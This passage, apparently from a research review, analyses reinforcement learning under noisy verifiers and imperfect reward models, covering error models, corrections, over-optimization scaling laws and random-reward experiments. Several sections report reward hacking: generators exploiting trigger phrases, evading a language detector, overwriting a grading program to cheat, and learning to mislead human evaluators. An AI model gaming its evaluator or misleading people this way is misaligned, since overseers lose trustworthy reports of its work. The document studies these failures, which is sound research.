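| A single result | 0.854 | 0.875 |

All four error patterns give a program the same expected reward. But group noise either keeps the ranking of the programs or reverses it completely, while errors in individual rewards scramble it. Those individual errors lower the score by about three to five points, although most of the noisy scores come from only one or two runs. Real verifiers often misjudge individual programs, so the result for 20% group noise doesn't show that a verifier could misjudge 20% of programs and lower the score by less than a point.

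A little evidence comes from outside programming. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen3 8B scored 0.540 before training, 0.600 after clean training and 0.603 after training with 30% group noise. Each trained result comes from one run.

The researchers also tried verifiers with errors of their own, replacing the unit tests with language models that read a program and a test and predicted whether the program would pass. Qwen3 8B started at 0.487 and reached a best score of 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter verifier, 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter one and 0.900 with clean tests. The small verifier produced about 53% of the gain from clean tests and the large one about 93%, though each verifier was used in only one run.

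The generator improved a great deal when trained with a verifier half its size, which gives the optimistic view some support. But training with the larger verifier came much closer to the results of clean training, and that verifier was at least as large as the generator. Both verifiers recognized more than 90% of correct results, so the smaller one's problem wasn't that it missed good work. The generator trained with the smaller verifier also fell back to 0.652 by the end, possibly because it learned to exploit the verifier's systematic errors.

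### When noise slows learning and when it reverses it

Rad and colleagues ask whether noise changes only the rate of learning or also its "fate", meaning where training ends up. In their simplest model, the generator gives a wrong answer to a problem with probability $b$, and GRPO changes that probability in many small steps:

$$\frac{db}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,b^2(1-b)^2.$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive when $b$ is between 0 and 1, so the sign of $J$ determines the direction of change. If $J$ is positive, wrong answers die out. If $J$ is zero, the generator drifts without improving, and if $J$ is negative, wrong answers take over. According to the model, noise that leaves $J$ above zero slows training but doesn't change the final result.

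Rad and colleagues give a rule of thumb that a verifier with a $J$ of 0.5 needs about twice as many steps as a perfect one. Their equation gives this result when the generator already gets half its answers right, but noise also affects $\sigma$. In the example with 5% correct answers, the errors raise $\sigma$ from 0.22 to 0.47, and learning starts more than four times slower than with a perfect verifier. A noisy evaluator therefore slows learning most on hard problems.

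They tested the model by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems with independent errors in the verdicts. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 steps. The last column shows the share of 594 validation problems that the generator solved on the first attempt. Before training, it solved 12.8%.

| $J$ | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
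| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.16% |

The results clearly show the boundary at zero. A verifier that rejected 70% of correct programs still improved the generator, while one slightly worse than guessing destroyed nearly all of the generator's ability. The shared end point is still only a prediction. The noisy runs finished below the clean one, and training stopped after two passes through the data, so nobody knows whether they would have caught up. Rad and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

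The two verifiers with a $J$ of 0.3 also gave different results, and false positives did more damage than false negatives. Rad and colleagues say this supports their prediction about the last stage of training, but they predicted the opposite, that convergence is faster when there are no false negatives. Their equation for the speed of learning does fit the result. At the starting accuracy of 12.8%, false positives raise $\sigma$ much more than false negatives do, so $J/\sigma$ is about 0.7 for the verifier with only false positives and 1.6 for the one with only false negatives.

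The claim that noise doesn't change the end point also holds only without a KL penalty, which the researchers set to zero in their experiments. They show that, with a penalty, the end point depends on $J$. We can estimate the size of this effect from the formula for optimal odds. When errors are independent, correct answers have an expected reward $J higher than incorrect ones, so their odds are multiplied by $e^{J/\beta}$ at the optimum. With $\beta = 0.1$, a generator that starts with 5% correct answers would end with 99.9% under a perfect verifier and about 89% under one with a $J$ of 0.5. The KL penalty limits the harm from overrated answers, but it also makes some of the accuracy loss from random errors permanent.

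### Correcting the reward for known errors

A developer who knows a verifier's error rates can try to undo their effect. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways to do it. Their backward correction replaces the reward $r$ with

$$\hat r = \frac{r - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}.$$

For the verifier with rates of 0.8 and 0.3, the corrected reward is 1.4 for an acceptance and −0.6 for a rejection. A correct answer then earns $0.8 \times 1.4 - 0.2 \times 0.6 = 1$ on average, and a wrong one earns $0.3 \times 1.4 - 0.7 \times 0.6 = 0$, the same as with a perfect verifier. Because the correction divides by $J$, the corrected rewards become very large when $J$ is small, which makes training unstable.

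The forward correction avoids the division and needs only the false-negative rate. It weights accepted answers by that rate and rejected answers by the rate minus one, here +0.2 and −0.8. The average weight is then zero for correct answers and −0.5 for wrong ones. Training makes wrong answers less likely, which leaves more probability for correct ones.

In standard GRPO, neither correction has any effect, because subtracting the group mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns rewards of 1.4 and −0.6 into the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0. Cai and colleagues therefore skip this normalization and pass the corrected values straight to the optimizer. Their corrected runs then differ from ordinary GRPO in both the correction and the missing normalization, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of any improvement comes from knowing the error rates.

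They tested the forward correction on mathematics problems with a rule-based checker that often rejected correct answers written in an unexpected format. A small language model, TinyV, rechecked a random tenth of the rejected answers to keep a running estimate of the false-negative rate. The table shows the average percentage of problems solved on the first attempt across six benchmarks.

| Generator | Untrained | Rule-based checker | Language-model judge | Checker with rechecks | Rechecks and forward correction |
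|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The full method beat the plain checker by 1.4 to 2.4 points and the untrained models by much more. The plain checker had therefore already provided most of the benefit, as one would expect on the optimistic view. Rechecks without the correction did worse than the plain checker for three of the four generators.

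The language-model judge did worse than the rule-based checker every time, and it left Llama-3.2-3B worse than before training. These results may still fit the theory. On 500 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language-model verifier wrongly accepted 168 and wrongly rejected 81. Those errors put $J$ at no more than about 0.04, however many of the 500 answers were correct. If the judge used in training was equally poor, we should expect the generators to learn almost nothing from it.

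Two other results are harder to reconcile with the optimistic view. In one experiment, Cai and colleagues set the false-positive rate to 20% and the false-negative rate to 5% for some answer formats and 45% for others. $J$ was therefore 0.75 or 0.35, both well above zero. Uncorrected training still lowered the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 20.3% to 17.6%. Training with the forward correction raised it to 31.9%, even though a single rate can't describe errors that vary with format. Skipping the standardization may explain some of that recovery, and a run that skipped it without using any error rates would help test this.

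In the other result, noise damaged an ability that the training didn't target. Llama-3.2-3B scored 60.7% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, before it trained on mathematics. It scored 61.1% after clean training but only 50.0% after uncorrected noisy training. The paper's default error rates give a $J$ of 0.7, the same as 15% group noise, which lowered Qwen3 8B's score by only half a point in the programming experiment. The two results don't contradict each other, because the models, tasks and error patterns all differ, but they show that a positive $J$ doesn't guarantee that noise is harmless.

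### The assumption about where errors fall

The optimistic case assumes that errors are redrawn each time and are unrelated to any feature the generator can learn to produce. Rad and colleagues built their artificial noise this way, as did Plesner and colleagues, who warn that their controlled experiments don't cover a verifier's persistent blind spots.

Cai and colleagues work out what changes when the verifier's errors are not independent. The expected update gains an extra term, which is the covariance, among equally correct answers, between the verifier's errors and the direction in which each response moves the generator. This term is zero when the errors are independent, but it can be large when the same feature of a response both affects the verifier's score and becomes more common with training.

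For example, suppose 1% of wrong answers contain a phrase that the verifier always accepts, and it accepts 29% of the other wrong answers. The overall false-positive rate is still about 0.3, and with a true-positive rate of 0.8, $J$ is still about 0.5. But a wrong answer with the phrase earns a reward of 1, while a correct answer earns 0.8 on average. Training therefore favors wrong answers with the phrase over correct ones, and as the phrase spreads, the false-positive rate rises and $J$ falls.

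## The view that training exploits the evaluator's errors

If a verifier accepts 80% of correct answers but accepts every answer that contains a certain phrase, a generator can get the highest reward by including the phrase, even when its answer is wrong. Some researchers expect training to produce this behavior because an optimizer reinforces whatever scores highest, whether or not the score is correct. On this view, a low error rate at the start of training offers little protection if the generator can learn to trigger the verifier's errors.

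The formula for the optimal odds gives a rough estimate of the damage. The table applies it to the same example, with a generator that answers correctly 5% of the time before training, and shows the mix of answers that maximizes reward minus the KL penalty.

| KL coefficient | Correct | Wrong, with the phrase | Other wrong answers | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.0% | 0.95% | 94.05% | 0.32 |
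| 0.2 | 33.5% | 17.3% | 49.2% | 0.58 |
| 0.1 | 39.7% | 55.7% | 4.6% | 0.89 |
| 0.05 | 8.8% | 91.2% | 0.0% | 0.98 |

As the penalty weakens, the average reward keeps rising, but the share of correct answers rises to about 40% and then falls to 9%. If the verifier had accepted a random 30% of all wrong answers, a penalty coefficient of 0.05 would have produced 99.9% correct answers. The difference comes entirely from a phrase that appeared in fewer than 1% of answers before training.

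### Measuring over-optimization

Researchers had often seen over-optimization, but measuring it carefully takes a great many human judgments. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a large reward model in place of people:

1. InstructGPT's reward model, with 6 billion parameters, served as the reference evaluator. It compared 100,000 pairs of responses, and the response it scored higher always counted as the better one.
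2. The researchers trained much smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons.
3. They optimized a generator against each small reward model and scored the results with the large one.

They optimized either with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, or with best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the generator writes $n$ responses and the small reward model picks one. Best-of-$n$ changes the distribution of responses without changing any weights, and the KL divergence of the new distribution from the original generator is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. For $n = 1{,}000$, this is about 5.9 nats (the unit of KL divergence when the logarithm is natural).

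Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that two simple formulas fit the reference score $R$, measured from the generator's starting quality:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, $a$ measures how fast quality improves at first, and $b$ measures how strongly over-optimization then reduces it. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$, which is good evidence that it wasn't just fitted after the fact.

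Setting the derivatives to zero gives the peaks. For best-of-$n$,

$$a - 2bd = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = \frac{a}{2b}, \qquad R^* = \frac{a^2}{4b}.$$

For reinforcement learning,

$$a - b\log d - b = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = e^{a/b - 1}, \qquad R^* = b\,d^*.$$

(A caption in the paper gives $a/2b$ as the maximum best-of-$n$ score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

For example, if $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, the best-of-$n$ curve is symmetrical. It peaks at 0.63 when $d$ is 1.25 (equivalent to choosing the best of about 12 responses) and returns to zero when $d$ is 2.5, where choosing the best of about 1,400 responses is no better than taking the first one. The reinforcement-learning curve rises steeply to 1.0 at $d = 1$, then more gradually to a peak of 1.8 near $d = 4.5$, and declines slowly to zero near $d = 12$. In the experiments, too, reinforcement learning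 used much more KL than best-of-$n$, both to improve the generator and to over-optimize it. A developer therefore can't infer much about a safe KL limit for one method from a safe limit for the other.

### Why quality falls instead of leveling off

Random error alone wouldn't make true quality peak and then fall. If a reward model's score is the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, each extra point of reward brings a fixed fraction of a point in true quality, so quality rises more slowly than reward but never falls. The fraction is the variance of the true scores divided by the combined variance of true scores and noise, or one half if the two variances are equal.

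Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers are always better in that data, for example, the reward model learns to favor length, and the optimizer makes answers longer until the extra length no longer helps. This explanation is compatible with the evidence that training tolerates random noise, and it suggests why that evidence doesn't apply to learned reward models.

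Larger reward models delayed the fall. With reinforcement learning, $a$ was nearly the same for every size of reward model, while $b$ shrank smoothly as the reward model grew. Small changes in $b$ have large effects because the peak depends exponentially on $a/b$. In the illustration, lowering $b$ from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from $d = 4.5$ to $d = 10.3$ and raises its height from 1.8 to 3.1.

More labels also raised the peak, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size stayed close to chance. Repeating the same data made little difference. Four passes through 2,000 comparisons left the loss at 0.684, compared with 0.686 after one pass and 0.693 for guessing. One pass through 8,000 comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

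A generator with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion but did not over-optimize sooner. Both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites this finding but cautions that it rests on only two sizes. It also cites evidence from other settings that more capable agents often exploit a badly specified reward more. It would therefore be unwise to conclude that a weak reward model is equally safe for a generator of any size.

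No person judged the optimized responses, which is the main limitation of these experiments. The large and small reward models were all based on GPT-3, so they may have shared errors that the measurements couldn't detect.

### Stopping early, penalizing drift and retraining

The simplest remedy is to stop training when the quality of the generator's output peaks. This works if a trusted evaluator can check the output often enough to detect when quality starts to fall. A developer who has only the weak reward model can't tell when to stop, because its score is still rising at that point.

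Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early. At any given KL divergence, generators trained with and without the penalty had the same reference score, but those trained with it scored higher on the small reward model, so the gap between apparent and real quality was wider. The penalty limits how far the generator moves but does not steer it away from the reward model's errors. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

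Another remedy is to collect new labels on the generator's current outputs and retrain the reward model. If training covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the formula predicts

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(a - b\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(a - b\log d) + b\,d\log k.$$

The last term is the benefit of retraining. It grows with $\log k$, so going from one stage to two helps as much as going from two to four. In the illustration, two stages would raise the score at $d = 4.5$ from 1.8 to 3.0. Gao and colleagues derived this benefit but did not measure it, and they assumed that $a$ and $b$ stay the same at every stage and that distances add up. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise describes retraining as slowing over-optimization, with smaller gains in each round.

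### What later work has revised

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of label count. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the permitted KL divergence, the largest possible gain in true reward is roughly

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards among responses and $p$ reflects how far labels for one prompt help with others. Up to $K \approx \log(pM)$, moving further from the original generator can bring real improvement. Beyond that, the labels contain too little information to support more.

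They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter reference evaluator and three sizes of reward model, from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely for all three sizes, although $\log M$ fitted equally well for the smallest. The pattern also held with noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the clean ones.

If the gain is proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, then 500 times as many labels raise it by only about 40%, though the measured increase may differ because the fitted curves also include a constant. The permitted KL divergence should grow slowly too. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises $\log M$ from 9.2 to 11.5, which justifies a KL limit about 25% higher. This rule can be used to adjust a limit that already works, but not to choose the first one, because nobody knows $p$ in advance.

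Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses from a fixed generator in their experiments, and they leave training the generator to future work. Their formula also levels off where Gao and colleagues saw a decline, so it predicts how much a developer can gain but not how much harm optimizing too much would do.

The decline also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality, and finds that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits their results. Correcting for response length, which models commonly exploit, did not stop the over-optimization and may have made it worse.

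### Errors that follow a pattern

A systematic error depends on some property of the prompt or response besides correctness, such as its format or wording, so the generator may be able to learn to trigger or avoid it. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared systematic errors with random ones by adding each kind to a perfect checker for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B. Both models initially answered about 20% of the sums correctly and reached about 90% when trained with the perfect checker.

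Random errors and systematic rejections of correct answers mostly delayed learning. Even a checker that rejected every answer in English only slowed the generators. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive words that confused the language detector.

Checkers that systematically accepted wrong answers did lasting harm. When the checker accepted answers that were merely close to the right one, the false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 within about 50 steps. Almost every response then earned the same reward, and learning stopped. When the checker accepted anything containing the word "Certainly", the generator also stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", accuracy fell almost to zero.

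The two words had different effects because of what came with them. A response that opened with "Certainly" usually continued with ordinary, mostly correct arithmetic. A response with "python" in it contained a program that nothing ever ran, followed by an invented output. Egashira and colleagues capture this with the conditional advantage, which is the average true advantage of the responses that contain a trigger:

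$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i).$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of responses containing trigger $t$, and $A^*$ is the advantage a perfect checker would have given. In a group of four with one correct response, the true advantage is +1.73 for the correct response and −0.58 for each of the others. A trigger that appears in the correct response and one wrong one has a $C$ of +0.58, and one that appears in two wrong responses has a $C$ of −0.58. The researchers found that common triggers with a negative $C$ led to collapse, while triggers with a positive $C$ led to a plateau, even if they were rare at first. Rare triggers with a negative $C$ tended to die out before the generator could exploit them.

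The generator can learn to exploit an error only if it produces outputs that trigger the error often enough for the optimizer to reinforce them. The phrase in the opening example was rare, so an actual run might never reach the optimum in the table, which shows where unlimited training would lead.

Another result is strong evidence against judging evaluators by their error rates. The researchers changed the checker that accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer so that it accepted them on only one side. The new checker made fewer errors at the start of training but produced worse generators, probably because it pushed them steadily toward overestimates or underestimates.

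When a perfect checker was used for one step in ten, performance that would otherwise have plateaued improved after a delay, but preventing collapse required using the checker for half the steps. The generators usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. This remedy is of limited use when no available checker can judge the model reliably.

### Evaluators with errors of their own

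Egashira and colleagues deliberately introduced the errors they studied. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) review 58 studies of faulty verifiers, many of which involve errors that nobody introduced on purpose. They conclude that the harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the generator can find and reproduce the error. The table lists some of the worst cases they report.

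| Evaluator | What happened in training |
|---|---|
| Language model that accepts stock openings | 94% of outputs became "Thought Process:" |
| Language model that gives yes-or-no verdicts | 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers |
| Model that scores individual reasoning steps, used as the main reward | Accuracy on school mathematics fell from 71% to 31% |
| Program that the generator could overwrite | The generator cheated in 99.9% of attempts and solved 1.2% of problems |

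The first three evaluators are learned models, so these results are more relevant to weak reward models than results from unit tests. Policies trained with generative judges, which write out an assessment, can also peak and then decline. But most of the evidence comes from a narrow set of experiments. Of the 46 studies that train a generator, 44 use a Qwen model, and several central results come from a single run or a single generator-judge pair.

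In the second case in the table, the researchers also directly tested retraining a judge on its own failures. They searched for short strings that the judge wrongly accepted and fine-tuned it to reject them. The mean number of false positives during training fell from 655 to 42, and the retrained judges prevented all eight collapses that had occurred across two datasets. A new search still found strings that the retrained judges wrongly accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

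Another common proposal is to train an ensemble of reward models and trust a high score only when they agree. The hope is that a response exploiting one model's mistake will score badly with the others. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) recommends ensembles as a practical way to estimate uncertainty. According to the title of one paper that Aouad and colleagues cite, ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

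Combining several judges helps less when they make the same errors. Gupta and Joshi report that nine leading language-model judges together provided about as much information as two independent votes. The usual formula for correlated votes, $9/(1 + 8\rho) = 2$, gives an average correlation of about 0.44 between their errors. Methods for correcting the correlation have had mixed results on fixed test sets, and none of the reviewed studies tried them in reinforcement learning. Adding more judges of the same kind is therefore unlikely to stop a generator from exploiting the errors they share.

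### People can be the exploited evaluator

A human check is the usual protection against a faulty reward model. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether this check still works after a model is trained on human approval. They used two generators of about 7 billion parameters each, one to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and the other to write programs.

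For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on judgments of such arguments and a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For the programs, there were too few human judgments to train a reward model, so the reward depended on each problem's two simplest tests. This imitated the human evaluators, who typically wrote two or three simple tests.

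Evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program. The researchers knew the right answers.

| Task and reward | Change in approval, in points | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
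| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in every case, while correctness barely changed. Each question had only two possible answers, so evaluators with an error rate of 58.5% did worse than chance. Most individual evaluators became less accurate, and they spent at least as much time on the trained generators' outputs as on the untrained ones'. The generators had learned to invent or select evidence that looked authoritative. They also wrote tangled programs that passed the evaluators' own tests, which had played no part in training.

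When Wen and colleagues trained generators on true correctness instead, correctness improved and wrong answers misled people far less often. This control shows that the problem came from the flawed reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

The time limits probably made the effect larger. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which few people can read in three minutes, so evaluators had to rely on what the generator quoted. The programming reward was also a deliberately crude imitation of human checking. But in practice people often judge long outputs in a hurry, and a developer who tracked only approval would have seen steady progress. The generator was trained on a reward based on human judgment and then evaluated by people, which is a subtler version of evaluating a model with the same reward model used to train it.

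### Leaky tests that did little damage

Not every persistent error leads to exploitation. MBPP, the set of Python problems that Plesner and colleagues used, has only about three tests per problem, and some wrong programs pass them every time. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained two sets of generators on 250 of these problems, rewarding one set using the original tests and the other using about a hundred stricter tests per problem. Everything else was the same, and Zhang chose the main analysis in advance.

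The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but generators trained with the stricter tests scored only 0.20 points higher on new problems than those trained with the original tests (90% interval −0.42 to +0.74). The share of rewarded programs that were false positives did not grow over 400 steps, or over 800 steps in runs with two other model families.

The design of the reward helps explain the difference from the opening example, where wrong answers with the phrase earned more than correct ones. Here, a correct program usually passes the weak tests too, so it earns the same reward as a wrong program that passes them. The flaws also differ from problem to problem, so the generator has no single trick to learn. On the problem with the most persistent flaw, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different from one another.

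The result limits the exploitation view, but less than the small gap suggests. Training improved performance on new problems by only about two points, so a loss of 0.75 points, the top of Zhang's margin of uncertainty, would be more than a third of the gain. The generators had at most 1.5 billion parameters and the programs were short, so a more capable generator might find ways to exploit the evaluator that these could not. On close inspection, only about half of the false positives in the main experiment were wrong programs, because some of the stricter tests were faulty.

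Zhang also sampled programs from the models before any training. For 9 of the 11 most persistent flaws, programs that passed the weak tests produced the characteristic wrong output at least as often before training as after. The weak tests had rewarded mistakes the models were already making, and there was no sign that training had taught them new ones.

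## The view that weak rewards only bring out what the generator already knows

Zhang's leaky tests rewarded mistakes that the generators were already making. Training can reinforce useful behavior in the same way, and some researchers think this is the main reason that poor rewards appear to work. On this view, the generator gained its ability in pretraining, when it learned to predict large amounts of text, and reinforcement learning only makes it use its best methods more often. Researchers call this elicitation, and Burns and colleagues give a similar explanation for why strong models can learn from weak labels. If elicitation explains a gain, the gain is poor evidence of the evaluator's quality, because a much worse evaluator might have produced it too.

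All reinforcement learning of this kind works on behavior the generator already has. *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (2025) derives this from the formula for the optimal odds, which multiplies an answer's starting probability, so an answer that starts at zero stays there. The same limit applies with a perfect evaluator, so the dispute is about whether the information in the reward determines which behavior becomes more likely.

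### Training on random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with extra pretraining on mathematics, using GRPO without a KL penalty. They varied only the reward. The model initially scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems.

| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | The correct answer | +29.1 |
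| Majority vote | The untrained model's most common answer out of 64 | +27.1 |
| Incorrect | A particular wrong answer that the model often gives | +24.1 |
| Random | A coin flip | +21.4 |
| Format | Any answer in a box | +13.8 |

Rewarding responses by coin flip produced 74% of the gain from rewarding correct answers. This is the cleanest test of elicitation because the other poor rewards contain some information. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) points out that a format reward depends on the response and an incorrect-answer reward depends on a verifier, while a random reward depends on neither.

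The result did not carry over to other model families. When Shao and colleagues trained eight more models, the random and incorrect rewards almost never helped the Llama and OLMo models and sometimes made them worse. OLMo improved substantially only with ground-truth rewards.

The researchers traced much of the difference to a behavior they call code reasoning. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. It was right 60.9% of the time with Python and 28.0% without. (A table in the paper gives 35.0% for answers without Python, but only 28.0% fits the overall score of 49.4%.) Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with Python to 95.6%.

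One test of whether Python caused the improvement was to force every answer to begin with "Let's solve this using Python." This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 64.4%, a gain of 15 points without any training. The same opening lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%, so a reward that amplified Python would have hurt that model.

Python use explains only part of the gain. If every answer had used Python with the original 60.9% accuracy, the score would have risen by only 11.5 points. When Shao and colleagues withheld the reward from any response containing Python, the format reward stopped working, but the incorrect reward helped as much as before on MATH-500. They suggest that other changes, such as less repetition, also contribute. Under ground-truth rewards, Python use rose at first, then fell as the generator got better at solving problems in words, which looks more like learning than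 a change of habit.

### How a coin flip can push in one direction

A random reward has no preference between responses, so the average advantage of any response is zero and the average update should be too. Shao and colleagues argue that PPO's clipping, which GRPO also uses, breaks this balance:

1. The generator writes 1,024 responses, and the optimizer makes eight updates from them. After the first update, each token's probability has moved a little from its value at the time of writing.
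2. Once a token has risen more than 20%, clipping ignores further rewards for it but still counts penalties. On average, the token gets pushed back down.
3. Once a token has fallen more than 20%, clipping ignores further penalties but still counts rewards, so the token gets pushed back up.
4. A token that started at a probability of 0.85 can't rise by 20%, because that would take it to 1.02. It therefore never gets the downward push, though it gets the upward one if it falls below 0.68. A token that started at 0.02 gets pushed down as soon as it passes 0.024.

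On average, clipping favors tokens that were already likely. Accuracy rises if those tokens tend to begin good solutions and falls if they tend to begin bad ones.

Sampling can also change the generator's habits, because individual updates are not zero even if their average may be. Suppose three of four responses use Python, and coin-flip rewards happen to accept two responses and reject two. The advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The net push toward Python is +1 if the response without Python is rejected and −1 if it is accepted. Both outcomes are equally likely, so the generator's habits drift randomly. When all four responses use Python, their advantages add up to zero and there is no net push, so a habit that takes over by luck tends to stay for a while.

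Experiments disagree about whether random rewards need clipping to improve a model. In the main comparison by Shao and colleagues, random rewards gave no reliable gain over 650 steps without clipping, though some unclipped runs with other random seeds did improve. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *Exploration vs Exploitation* and found that unclipped runs often improved, while some clipped runs got worse. Clipping affected no more than 0.2% of tokens.

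Chen and colleagues also calculate that the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, and conclude that clipping provides no meaningful signal. This calculation is weaker evidence than their training runs because it compares only the sizes of the two parts, not their directions. The ordinary part averages to zero, so a small but consistent correction could still matter over hundreds of updates. In their runs, clipping clearly made the generator's outputs less varied, while training without it made them more varied. Accuracy sometimes rose in both cases, so lower variety can't be the cause of the gains either. Clipping probably isn't necessary for an improvement, though it may make one more likely on some models.

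### Who benefits from a random reward?

Chen and colleagues propose that only strong generators benefit from random rewards. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model fine-tuned on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of training with random rewards and no clipping. Its training then became unstable and its score dropped, but it also improved with clipping. Qwen2.5-Math-7B no longer improved when Chen and colleagues replaced its training problems with harder ones from the AIME, an American mathematics competition.

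Their explanation starts from a group of $G$ responses, of which $n_c$ are correct. With perfect rewards, the correct responses would together get a push of $n_c(1 - n_c/G)$ before division by the standard deviation. The expected loss from replacing those rewards with coin flips is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta] = \frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{G}.$$

With 16 responses, the loss is 4 when eight are correct and 1.75 when fourteen are. The smaller loss may explain why Chen and colleagues saw smoother training in strong generators. It doesn't explain why any generator improves, because the expected loss exactly equals the push that perfect rewards would have given, which leaves an average push toward correct answers of zero for strong and weak generators alike. The formula is also symmetrical, so a generator with two correct responses out of sixteen has the same loss as one with fourteen.

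### When the wrong labels were partly right

Another problem with the incorrect reward in *Spurious Rewards* is that some of its labels were correct. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 20 of the supposedly incorrect labels and found that eight were correct, either because the problem had several valid answers or because the label was the right answer in a different notation. They then used GPT-5 Pro to list every valid answer to each problem and GPT-5 to catch equivalent forms, and checked samples by hand. This removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems with incorrect labels.

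Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on the cleaned-up wrong labels scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than the same model trained on correct labels, and 8.5 to 10 points lower on competition problems. Training on the wrong labels did no better than rewarding the model for putting its answer in a box. In the original study, the gap on MATH-500 was 5 points, though the two studies used different training settings.

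Zhu and Kang say these results invalidate earlier claims that training tolerates noise. The results do refute the claim that wrong labels are nearly as good as right ones, but they fit the elicitation view rather well, because a generator trained entirely on wrong labels still did better on its first attempt than the untrained model did. The labels were wrong answers that the same model had produced, so it could earn rewards by doing more of what it already did.

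The random-reward result also still holds, since a coin-flip reward uses no labels that could be accidentally correct. In their closest experiment, Zhu and Kang assigned each problem a random whole number from 1 to 1,000 as its answer. The model ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below where it started. This is a harsher test than a coin flip, because it rewards only answers that match an arbitrary number, and nearly all of the matching answers are wrong.

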